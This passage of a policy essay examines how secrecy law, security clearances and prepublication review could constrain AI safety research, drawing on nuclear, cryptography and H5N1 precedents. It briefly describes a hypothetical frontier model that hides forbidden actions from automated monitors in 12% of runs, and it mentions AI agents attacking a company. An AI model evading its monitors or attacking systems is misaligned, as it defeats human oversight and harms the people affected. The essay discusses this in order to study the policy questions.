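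Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. People read and discuss algorithms, but nobody communicates with another person through trillions of numbers. That distinction seems right for most released models but creates a problem for safety research. A researcher who has trained a small model to evade monitoring may want to release it so that others can check her result. The model is her best evidence, but it has much weaker legal protection than her written conclusion.

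### The researcher with a clearance

A clearance holder signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. She promises not to disclose classified information to unauthorised people, to ask an official if she is unsure whether something is classified, and to hand over any money she earns from a breach. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a second agreement. It requires them to submit writing for review before they show it to a publisher if it contains or appears to contain such material, or describes the activities behind it. The agency promises an answer within 30 working days.

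Under Obama's order, a leak does not automatically declassify information. A cleared researcher therefore cannot safely repeat a classified test result even after newspapers have published it, though people without a clearance can quote it freely. The order's protections for people who challenge a classification do not cover documents submitted for prepublication review.

The Supreme Court approved prepublication review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still ruled against him because he had broken a promise to submit the book, and it let the government take all his profits. It decided the case without hearing oral argument, and three justices dissented.

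Five former officials brought a broader challenge in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). They argued that reviewers at the CIA, the NSA and other agencies used vague standards, took too long, and treated favoured former officials better than critics. The Fourth Circuit accepted that they had the right to sue, but held that the review systems were reasonable under *Snepp* and clear enough to satisfy the Constitution. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. A court can still review a particular deletion. But an author who suspects that reviewers have held her manuscript for eight months because it calls for a halt has no easy way to prove it, and the debate may move on while she waits.

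Courts have even less power to review decisions about the clearance itself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears appeals from federal employees could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whether someone will protect secrets is the executive branch's job. Lower courts have mostly followed this ruling, but the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether a president may revoke a clearance to punish speech.

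Presidents and agencies had revoked critics' security clearances before, most famously that of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, but usually through some form of individual assessment. In 2025, the Trump administration revoked them in groups. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances still held by 49 former intelligence officials. They had signed a public letter in 2020 suggesting that emails attributed to Joe Biden's son might be part of a Russian operation. The order also covered John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser and later critic. A March memorandum revoked access to classified information for Biden, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and a dozen others, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former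 officials.

The most relevant case for a safety researcher is that of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and vouched for the security of the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked his clearance, citing, among other things, his denial that the election had been rigged, which was a finding he had made as a technical official. Trump also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. A company that needs cleared staff could easily conclude that it shouldn't employ outspoken critics, and no court would hear about the people it didn't hire.

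Several judges have since limited this use of clearances. In May and June 2025, four federal judges in Washington struck down orders that penalized law firms, in part by suspending their lawyers' clearances. The judges ruled that the orders were unconstitutional retaliation, and the government appealed. In December another judge, Amir Ali, temporarily blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance. He read *Egan* as protecting an agency's judgement about whether an individual is trustworthy, not a president's decision to remove someone's access as a penalty for his legal work. The government could still review Zaid's clearance through the normal process.

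These rulings help people when the government publicly states why it punished them. An agency that wants to remove a contractor for her opinions can simply say it doubts her judgement, and *Egan* will probably protect the agency. The 2025 orders show that the government can use this tool to punish opinions, but none of them cited a view about AI as a reason, so they don't show that anyone has used it against a safety view.

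### One paper, four researchers

Suppose a researcher gives a frontier model a set of tasks while automated monitors check for forbidden actions. In 12 of 100 runs, the model takes a forbidden action and hides it from the monitors. Her paper includes the prompts and code that produce the behaviour (the detail), the 12% rate (the finding), and her argument that developers should halt work on more capable models (the opinion).

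An American academic who used a public model and no federal money can publish her whole paper, because she did not produce it for the government and the export rules exempt what she publishes. If a federal grant paid for the work, she would have to send the agency anything she believed needed classifying, but the agency could not demand changes to unclassified results merely because it disliked part of the paper.

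A company employee who found the same thing in an unreleased model faces mostly private restrictions. Her contract and trade-secret law cover the prompts, the code and probably the 12%. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop her employer from dismissing her over the last section, though whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures. Export rules affect whom she can share unpublished technical details with, but they no longer apply if the company publishes the paper openly.

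A foreign national at an AI company faces the same restrictions as a colleague who is a citizen, and some additional ones. He may need an export licence to see the company's code. He may also lose access to the model altogether, as Anthropic's foreign staff did under the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026, and then he cannot produce findings that depend on it. The First Amendment protects his opinions while he lives in the United States, but officials have wide discretion over visas, so he has more reason than a citizen to worry that they are reading what he writes.

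The contractor with a clearance tested the model for an agency. Her prompts and results belong to the government or exist because of its contract, so the agency can classify them. She must submit her paper for review if it touches on material her agreements cover. Reviewers may delete secrets but not a former employee's opinions. At the CIA, they may also block writing by current staff that could impair the writer's work or the agency's. She could try publishing only the last section, which calls for a halt and contains no secrets. But she couldn't say what she had seen, and her clearance would still depend on the agency's opinion of her judgement.

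| Researcher | Detail: prompts and code | Finding: 12% evasion | Opinion: halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, public model | Free to publish, unless it contains Restricted Data | Free to publish | Free to publish |
| Company employee | Employer controls it; export rules apply until publication | Employer controls it | No government restriction, but she may lose her job |
| Foreign national at a company | May need a licence to see it | May lack the access needed to produce it | Protected speech, with possible visa worries |
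| Cleared contractor | Agency can classify it | Agency can classify it | Not classifiable, but review may delay it and she may lose her clearance |

### Proposals to classify or screen AI research

Some of the most ambitious proposals for restricting AI research come from people who want development to stop. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the legal study with Alex Mark, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the most credible way to avoid human extinction is to build the means to halt development worldwide and then use them. Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips.

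Mark and Scher consider a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would empower certain agencies to classify types of AI research, including private research, and scientists could publish their findings once the government had declassified them. Mark and Scher call this sound policy but say they do not specifically endorse making it a priority. They acknowledge that enforcing such a law against a researcher would probably be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would need hard evidence of the damage. In 1979 the government could point to Hiroshima and decades of weapons tests. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration for AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has since given government lawyers more concrete evidence, but breaking into one company falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

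Mark and Scher's reading of the cases also suggests that judges would not treat every danger alike. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to train designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher, who are discussing limits on releasing models, think a court could extend this reasoning to a model that helps people make biological weapons, but might find loss of control too abstract. If judges applied the same reasoning to research, the government could more easily restrict papers on misuse than papers on loss of control, even though misuse is the danger that security agencies most readily accept.

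In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how countries could check that others were obeying an international agreement banning certain research. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances in two recent models needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Inspectors could not realistically find every cluster that small, so many of his 28 verification mechanisms involve monitoring people. Researchers whose work came close to the banned kind would register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. They might also have monitoring software installed on their work computers, be interviewed by inspectors, and take polygraph tests, which Scher admits are unreliable. He guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

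In the United States, compulsory review of private papers would face the same First Amendment objection as classification. Courts sometimes accept licensing systems for speech, but according to Mark and Scher, they expect clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Clear standards would be hard to write because safety research often resembles the work that a halt would forbid. Scher leaves the definition of banned research open but suggests it might include work that would undermine the inspectors' methods. The paper on a model that hides from its monitors would presumably worry the inspectors, even though its author wants the halt they would be enforcing.

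Scher warns that, without safeguards, bad actors could use some of these mechanisms for political repression and for suppressing legitimate research. Even honest enforcement would affect some opinions more than others. Someone who believed that far more capable systems could be controlled would still be free to say so, but the experiments that might support that view would be illegal.

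## Case histories from nuclear weapons and reactor safety

The Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher take as a model for classifying AI research, applied for decades to American scientists who worked on a dangerous technology and sometimes opposed what the government did with it. Most of them depended on one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the wartime bomb project in 1947. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees, and its contractors employed another 135,000 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). From 1954 the law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it.

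Weapons design was secret by law, but most work on reactor safety was not. When the Atomic Energy Commission kept an unwelcome finding about reactors from the public, it could usually do so without classifying anything.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but advised against it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The eight members present argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its power went much further than the atomic bomb towards exterminating civilians. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it outright. The other two, Enrico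 Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Both groups addressed the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by replying that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation.

The committee also asked the AEC to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The statement would describe the scale of destruction but leave out how the bomb might be ignited, so the public could have debated the weapon without learning how to make one. President Truman instead ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, after a largely secret debate. In 1975, Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* still called the report "recently declassified" and judged the committee's advice basically correct.

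Opponents of the hydrogen bomb could write about it in public, within limits. When the physicist Hans Bethe criticised the project in *Scientific American* in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the magazine cut technical passages but left in his moral argument. An AEC officer supervised the burning of 3,000 copies that contained the cut passages. The publisher complained that the facts in them were already public.

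The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Its general manager set out the charges in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). Most concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and associations, and his delay in reporting a Soviet attempt to get information from him in 1943. But Nichols also wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. He also charged that distributing the committee's reports to senior staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory departed from an adviser's proper role.

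At the 1954 hearing, the AEC's lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the sentence "We believe a super bomb should never be produced" in his advice opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the programme itself, according to testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, testified that Oppenheimer had neither hindered the work nor recruited for it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*.

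The three-man hearing board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a newspaper report from that June, lists the majority's four grounds, including his "disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen-bomb programme. The majority also worried, as quoted in Time's *A Matter of Character*, that he had used his influence in ways "not necessarily related to the protection of the strongest offensive military interests". This comes close to an explicit test of viewpoint, because an adviser who had argued just as persuasively for bigger offensive weapons would have passed it.

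The commissioners made the final decision, voting four to one against Oppenheimer. The majority said they did not rely on his views in the 1949 debate, to which he was "of course, entitled" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). They relied on his associations and on defects of character, and the evidence for the defects was serious. Oppenheimer had admitted that his 1943 account of the Soviet approach was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". But the majority still used the 1949 debate as evidence of dishonesty. He had told the board that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous", although an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

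It is unclear whether Oppenheimer lost his clearance because of his opinions. Henry Smyth, the dissenting commissioner, pointed out in an opinion published with the Atomic Energy Commission's decision that responsible officials had known about the associations for years without thinking them disqualifying. The AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, before he opposed the hydrogen bomb. But other things had also changed since then. President Eisenhower had tightened the standard for government employees in April 1953, and Oppenheimer had recently met the intermediary from the 1943 affair again in Paris.

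None of the other seven scientists who signed the 1949 recommendations lost a clearance, and Rabi even succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. So opposing the bomb was not enough to get a scientist's clearance revoked. More likely, Oppenheimer's opposition gave officials a reason to reopen a file they would otherwise have left closed. If so, a dissenter with something embarrassing in her past has much more to fear than a colleague with the same past whose opinions suit officials.

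Scientists saw the danger immediately. The Council of the American Physical Society warned, in a statement printed by the American Institute of Physics, that an adviser in this position might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Scientists also protested openly, and the Federation of American Scientists recorded a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from 214 of them at Argonne, one of the AEC's own laboratories. The letter is evidence against a general silence, though signing with 213 colleagues is safer than being the only member of a secret panel to oppose a new weapon.

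The AEC published an unclassified transcript of Oppenheimer's hearing in June 1954. According to East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the government released the rest of the transcript only in October 2014, and scholars thought the new material tended to exonerate Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it, but she did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

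### The unpublished reactor accident study

The AEC suppressed a study of reactor accidents without needing a secrecy law. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory had published WASH-740, which estimated that the worst accident at a nuclear power plant could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update in 1964, when it was about to consider renewing the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government covered much of the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

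Some officials hoped that better knowledge of reactors would lower the estimates of harm from an accident. But reactors had also grown larger, so they contained more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team assumed that every safety system failed and the containment building broke open. One of its estimates was 45,000 deaths. It also calculated $17 billion in damage and found that contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

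Nobody could say how unlikely such an accident was. A contractor studied 1,500 reactor-years of operation (the combined running time of all the reactors in its sample) and was 95% confident that the chance was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. At that upper limit, a country with 1,000 reactors would average two catastrophes a year. The contractor believed the real risk was much lower but did not have enough data to show it. Another estimate, which relied partly on judgement, went as low as 1 in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

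Walker explains that the AEC faced a dilemma. Frightening numbers would help opponents of nuclear power, but if Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage would look so small that Congress might see no need for Price-Anderson. Clifford Beck, the official in charge, showed the drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group whose reactor safety committee urged him not to publish the results. Commissioner John Palfrey objected that the AEC was treating the risk of catastrophe as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to accept.

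Palfrey lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but didn't say how much more. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to report that the study existed. When David Pesonen, a campaigner against a proposed reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was true in the sense that the AEC had deliberately left the drafts unfinished.

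Pesonen still accused the AEC of suppression in *The Nation* that October, but he could not cite the figure of 45,000 deaths, although the industry committee had already seen the drafts. Walker thinks engineers lost little, because the update contained no important new method. Pesonen lost more, since the figure would have been his best evidence. Officials withheld it largely because they feared how opponents like him would use it, so this is one of the clearer examples of withholding meant to disadvantage a particular viewpoint.

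The number came out eight years later. The AEC refused Senator Mike Gravel's request for the old study but promised him a new one. In 1973 it released the old study after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue. By then it had hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability of accidents as well as the damage. The commissioners expected him to confirm the traditional figure of one in a million, but his draft of August 1974 put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher, and found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily. The AEC published it, which counts against the idea that agencies release only results that suit them. But Wellock shows that the commissioners had approved the study when they thought they knew the answer.

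### Gofman and Tamplin's radiation estimates

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at Livermore, an AEC weapons laboratory. In 1969 another scientist, Ernest Sternglass, claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed 400,000 infants. Gofman and Tamplin thought the true number was about 4,000. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic account, reports that AEC officials told them to publish their criticism of Sternglass without their own estimate, but they published the estimate anyway.

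That October they turned to the radiation limit for the general population, 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). In *Low dose radiation and cancer*, Gofman and Tamplin (1970) argued for cutting it to a tenth of that. They later calculated that 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer every year if everyone received the full permitted dose. For a population of about 200 million, that dose totals 34 million person-rads a year, which implies roughly one death per 1,000 person-rads. They also assumed that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, which scientists still dispute. The AEC could fairly object that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less than the limit.

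The AEC argued its case openly in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which rejected the two scientists' claim that the standards were inadequate. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks*, Gofman and Tamplin also faced strong efforts to censor their work, then lost nearly all their research funding and eventually their positions at Livermore.

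Whether the AEC was punishing them is harder to establish. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* directs readers to a conflicting account by John Totter, an AEC official who dealt with Gofman. The AEC was also reviewing Livermore's whole biomedical division in 1970, after cutting back its plans to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. They might have lost staff to a smaller budget even if they had kept quiet. Because the AEC funded their research, it could have punished them without revoking a clearance.

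Their view reached people who could act on it. They testified to a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie in November 1969. Robert Finch, the health secretary and chair of the Federal Radiation Council, then recommended a careful review of the evidence, and Steinfeld, the Surgeon General, asked for the review to begin. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that exposure at the limit might cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year. That was well below the two scientists' estimate of 32,000, but the committee agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high. The scientists were punished for their dissent, which damaged their careers, but they were not silenced and they helped to change the standard. The case doesn't show how many of their colleagues decided that changing the standard was not worth damaging their own careers.

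### The core-cooling hearings

A reactor that loses its cooling water can melt unless an emergency system floods the core. These systems became more important in 1966, when experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, however, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe before it reached the core.

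The AEC issued interim safety rules in June 1971 and opened public hearings on them the following January. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rules, drawing on the AEC's own documents and employees. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against adopting the rules. Specialists from Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, described their own doubts under cross-examination.

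Wellock writes that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it, and that the agency came across as a zealous promoter of nuclear power. The pressure on such a witness came from his employer, which controlled his work and promotions, but no law made his doubts secret. At the hearings, opponents had lawyers and the right to question him. As a result, these doubts became public within about a year, while the advice against the hydrogen bomb had stayed secret for about 25 years.

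The hearings continued into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. That December the AEC lowered the maximum temperature it would allow for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Its critics wanted more, but internal dissent had contributed to a stricter rule. The damage to the AEC's credibility contributed to Congress's 1974 vote to break up the agency and hand safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

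### Public campaigns on fallout and arms control

Some scientists campaigned publicly against nuclear policy throughout this period. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The same year, researchers and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout both contributed heavily to the agreement.

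The St Louis group didn't depend on the AEC for its evidence, because anyone could collect teeth. That may explain why critics of fallout did better than the opponents of the hydrogen bomb in 1949, who could not publicly describe what they opposed. Campaigners still faced government pressure. The State Department had refused Pauling a passport in 1952, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had gathered signatures for him. He refused, and the subcommittee backed down.

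People with clearances campaigned too. In 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb and advised the government on weapons, published an article against a planned missile-defence system. They used unclassified physics to argue that an enemy could overwhelm it cheaply with decoys. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Neither man lost his clearance. But in 1973 President Nixon abolished the White House science advisory committee, some of whose members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. The members could still speak publicly, but they lost their access to him.

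These campaigns show that nuclear secrecy did not silence safety dissent in general. It most affected people whose arguments depended on information only insiders could see.

### What the Moynihan Commission concluded

In the 1990s Congress asked a bipartisan commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to examine government secrecy as a whole. Its unanimous 1997 report describes secrecy as a form of regulation. Citizens can read and complain about most regulations, but they cannot know how far secrecy extends or what it covers.

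The commission found that too much secrecy leaves policymakers badly informed, lets officials escape responsibility and prevents the public from debating policy properly. It also argued that openness helps security, because people stop respecting classification when the government applies it to trivial material, and the secrets that matter become less safe. It wanted Congress to establish the classification system by law and to make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure. Congress never passed such a law, though Obama's 2009 order created the national declassification centre that the commission proposed.

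The commission's analysis fits the hydrogen-bomb debate well, since Truman's decision would have had more scrutiny if the committee's arguments had been public. It fits the reactor study badly because the AEC withheld the study without classifying it, so a better classification law would not have helped Pesonen. The analysis also covers harm to the country as a whole, but not whether that harm fell more heavily on some opinions than others.

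### How far the comparison with AI holds

The reactor study is the closest match to present arrangements for AI. The AEC, which had an interest in the nuclear industry's growth, examined a danger, discussed the results with the companies and told the public very little. CAISI has a similar conflict of interest because its parent, the Commerce Department, exists largely to promote American business. The conflict is milder because CAISI does not license AI models, and nobody depends on it as completely as the nuclear industry depended on the AEC.

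But because CAISI has less power than the AEC had, it also has fewer public obligations. The AEC had to hold hearings on emergency cooling because it was making binding rules, and the hearings made its employees' doubts public. Voluntary testing requires no comparable hearings, so no opposing lawyer is entitled to cross-examine a CAISI tester who thinks a test is misleading.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on ownership. Under the 1946 Act the AEC owned all fissionable material and the plants that made bomb components, so a weapons physicist who lost his clearance could not continue the same work elsewhere. No government agency has such a monopoly over AI, and AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A researcher who falls out with the government can move to a university, a non-profit or a foreign laboratory and test a commercial model there. She can then collect her own evidence, roughly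 as the St Louis group did. If the behaviour that worries her appears only in an unreleased model, her position is closer to that of the 1949 committee.

Private ownership also removes one route by which nuclear findings eventually became public. Cherry could threaten to sue for the Brookhaven drafts of the WASH-740 update because a federal agency held them. If an AI developer had written an equivalent study and left it unfinished, Cherry would have had no agency to sue, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies. The Act also exempts much of the confidential business information that companies give to agencies.

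## Case histories from cryptography and pathogen research

University cryptographers in the 1970s and virologists in 2011 needed no clearance to do their work, unlike nuclear weapons scientists, who depended on the Atomic Energy Commission for their materials, their data and usually their jobs. Officials who wanted to keep the cryptographers' or virologists' results out of print had to threaten or bargain with them, and much of this happened in public.

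### The 1977 letter

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking codes. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had long dominated the field in the United States. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. They used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified.

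The next year, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, was preparing a symposium with several papers on cryptography. It received a letter from Joseph Meyer warning that the society and the papers' authors might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress scholarship, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

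Hellman recalled that the penalty for breaking the export rules was something like five years in jail. According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Stanford's lawyer told him that applying the rules to research would violate the First Amendment, but warned that only a court could settle the matter. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, but faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. A letter that the NSA disowned had therefore changed who was willing to present the research, though the research still came out.

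### Patents and grants

The government used formal powers against two groups of inventors. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, an engineering professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret under the Invention Secrecy Act. The order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

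Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that they had to stop trying to sell the device and learned only from their patent attorneys that the NSA was behind the order. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October.

In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, agreed to send cryptography grant proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF official who made the agreement would not accept objections without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption system still in use. He argued that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and proposed that both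 men talk to the NSA about funding instead.

The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant, approved that December, required him to let the foundation review any potentially classifiable results and to delay publication for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to this wording and negotiated a substitute with the NSF. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. A researcher without a famous invention or a university willing to contest the terms might have changed topics by then.

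### Criticism of the government's cipher

Diffie and Hellman were also attacking the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. They thought its key was too short. The key had 56 binary digits, which gives 2^56, or about 72 million billion, possibilities. Diffie and Hellman proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try every key in

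2^56 / 10^12 ≈ 72,000 seconds

or about 20 hours. They put its cost at $20 million, well within a large government's budget. Government experts expected such a machine to cost more and take much longer to build.

The NSA did not silence this criticism. The cipher was public, so anyone could check the arithmetic, and the attempts at control gave the critics a bigger audience. Hellman's group had attracted national press attention by the October 1977 symposium, according to an article carried by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre. The House Committee on Government Operations gave more than 50 pages to public cryptography in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The mathematician Susan Landau attacked both the NSA's review of papers and its approach to grants in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*.

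But the critics failed to change the standard, which kept its 56-bit key. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

At the NSA's request, the designers of DES did not explain how they had chosen the cipher's central tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1994 one of the designers, Don Coppersmith of IBM, revealed that they had chosen the tables to resist a method of attack that was not publicly known when DES was designed. The secrecy protected a real technique, but it also kept the government from using its best evidence to answer its critics.

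### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Inman first wanted a law restricting cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, according to a Stanford Magazine article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). An internal NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival", and the agency had to negotiate instead. In 1980 the American Council on Education, a universities' association, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

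The group considered making authors submit all cryptography papers to the NSA. It decided against this partly because it had neither sought nor obtained security clearances, so it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals, and would explain, "to the extent feasible", any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could still ignore the outcome.

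By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the scheme. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction, but he does not say whether the authors changed either paper.

Davida wrote the study group's only dissent. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge of direct use in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. The NSA had the opposite concern, that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage.

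Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused problems. The agency reviewing the papers used cryptography itself and understood the work. AI research is far too large for such a scheme, but one limited to a narrow topic, such as ways of disabling the safeguards on frontier models, might be manageable.

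### The Corson report

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The disputes over cryptography were among the conflicts that led to the panel's work, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but universities and open publication accounted for very little of the resulting damage.

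The panel wanted most university research to be either classified or entirely open. It accepted a small grey area of fast-moving work with direct military uses, where a contract could give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. The university would still decide whether to publish, unless the government classified the work. Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research adopted the panel's general preference for openness but left out the grey area.

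In cryptography, the restrictions covered both findings and technical details, because a new cipher is both a discovery and a set of instructions. People remained free to express their opinions, but the burden was still somewhat uneven, since one of the NSA's worries was that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. Someone who believed that ordinary people should have strong encryption had to publish it to make it available, whereas a defender of the NSA needed to publish nothing. Supporters of strong encryption still won in the long run. The government kept export controls on encryption software into the 1990s, when plaintiffs challenged them in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, and then relaxed them.

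### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. In 2011 two teams altered it so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

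The NIH's outside advisers on the misuse of biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed the papers that autumn. They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, because scientists had been unsure of this. But they feared that the full papers would help someone make such a virus. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) recounts that the board therefore advised the journals to publish the papers without certain details.

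The plan was hard to carry out because nobody had set up a system for choosing which scientists would receive the full versions and sharing the papers with them securely, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. A recommendation to remove a few details therefore kept both papers entirely out of print for months. The list of mutations was also hard to classify as either detail or finding, because it might help an attacker build a virus but might also help health officials recognise a dangerous one in a poultry market.

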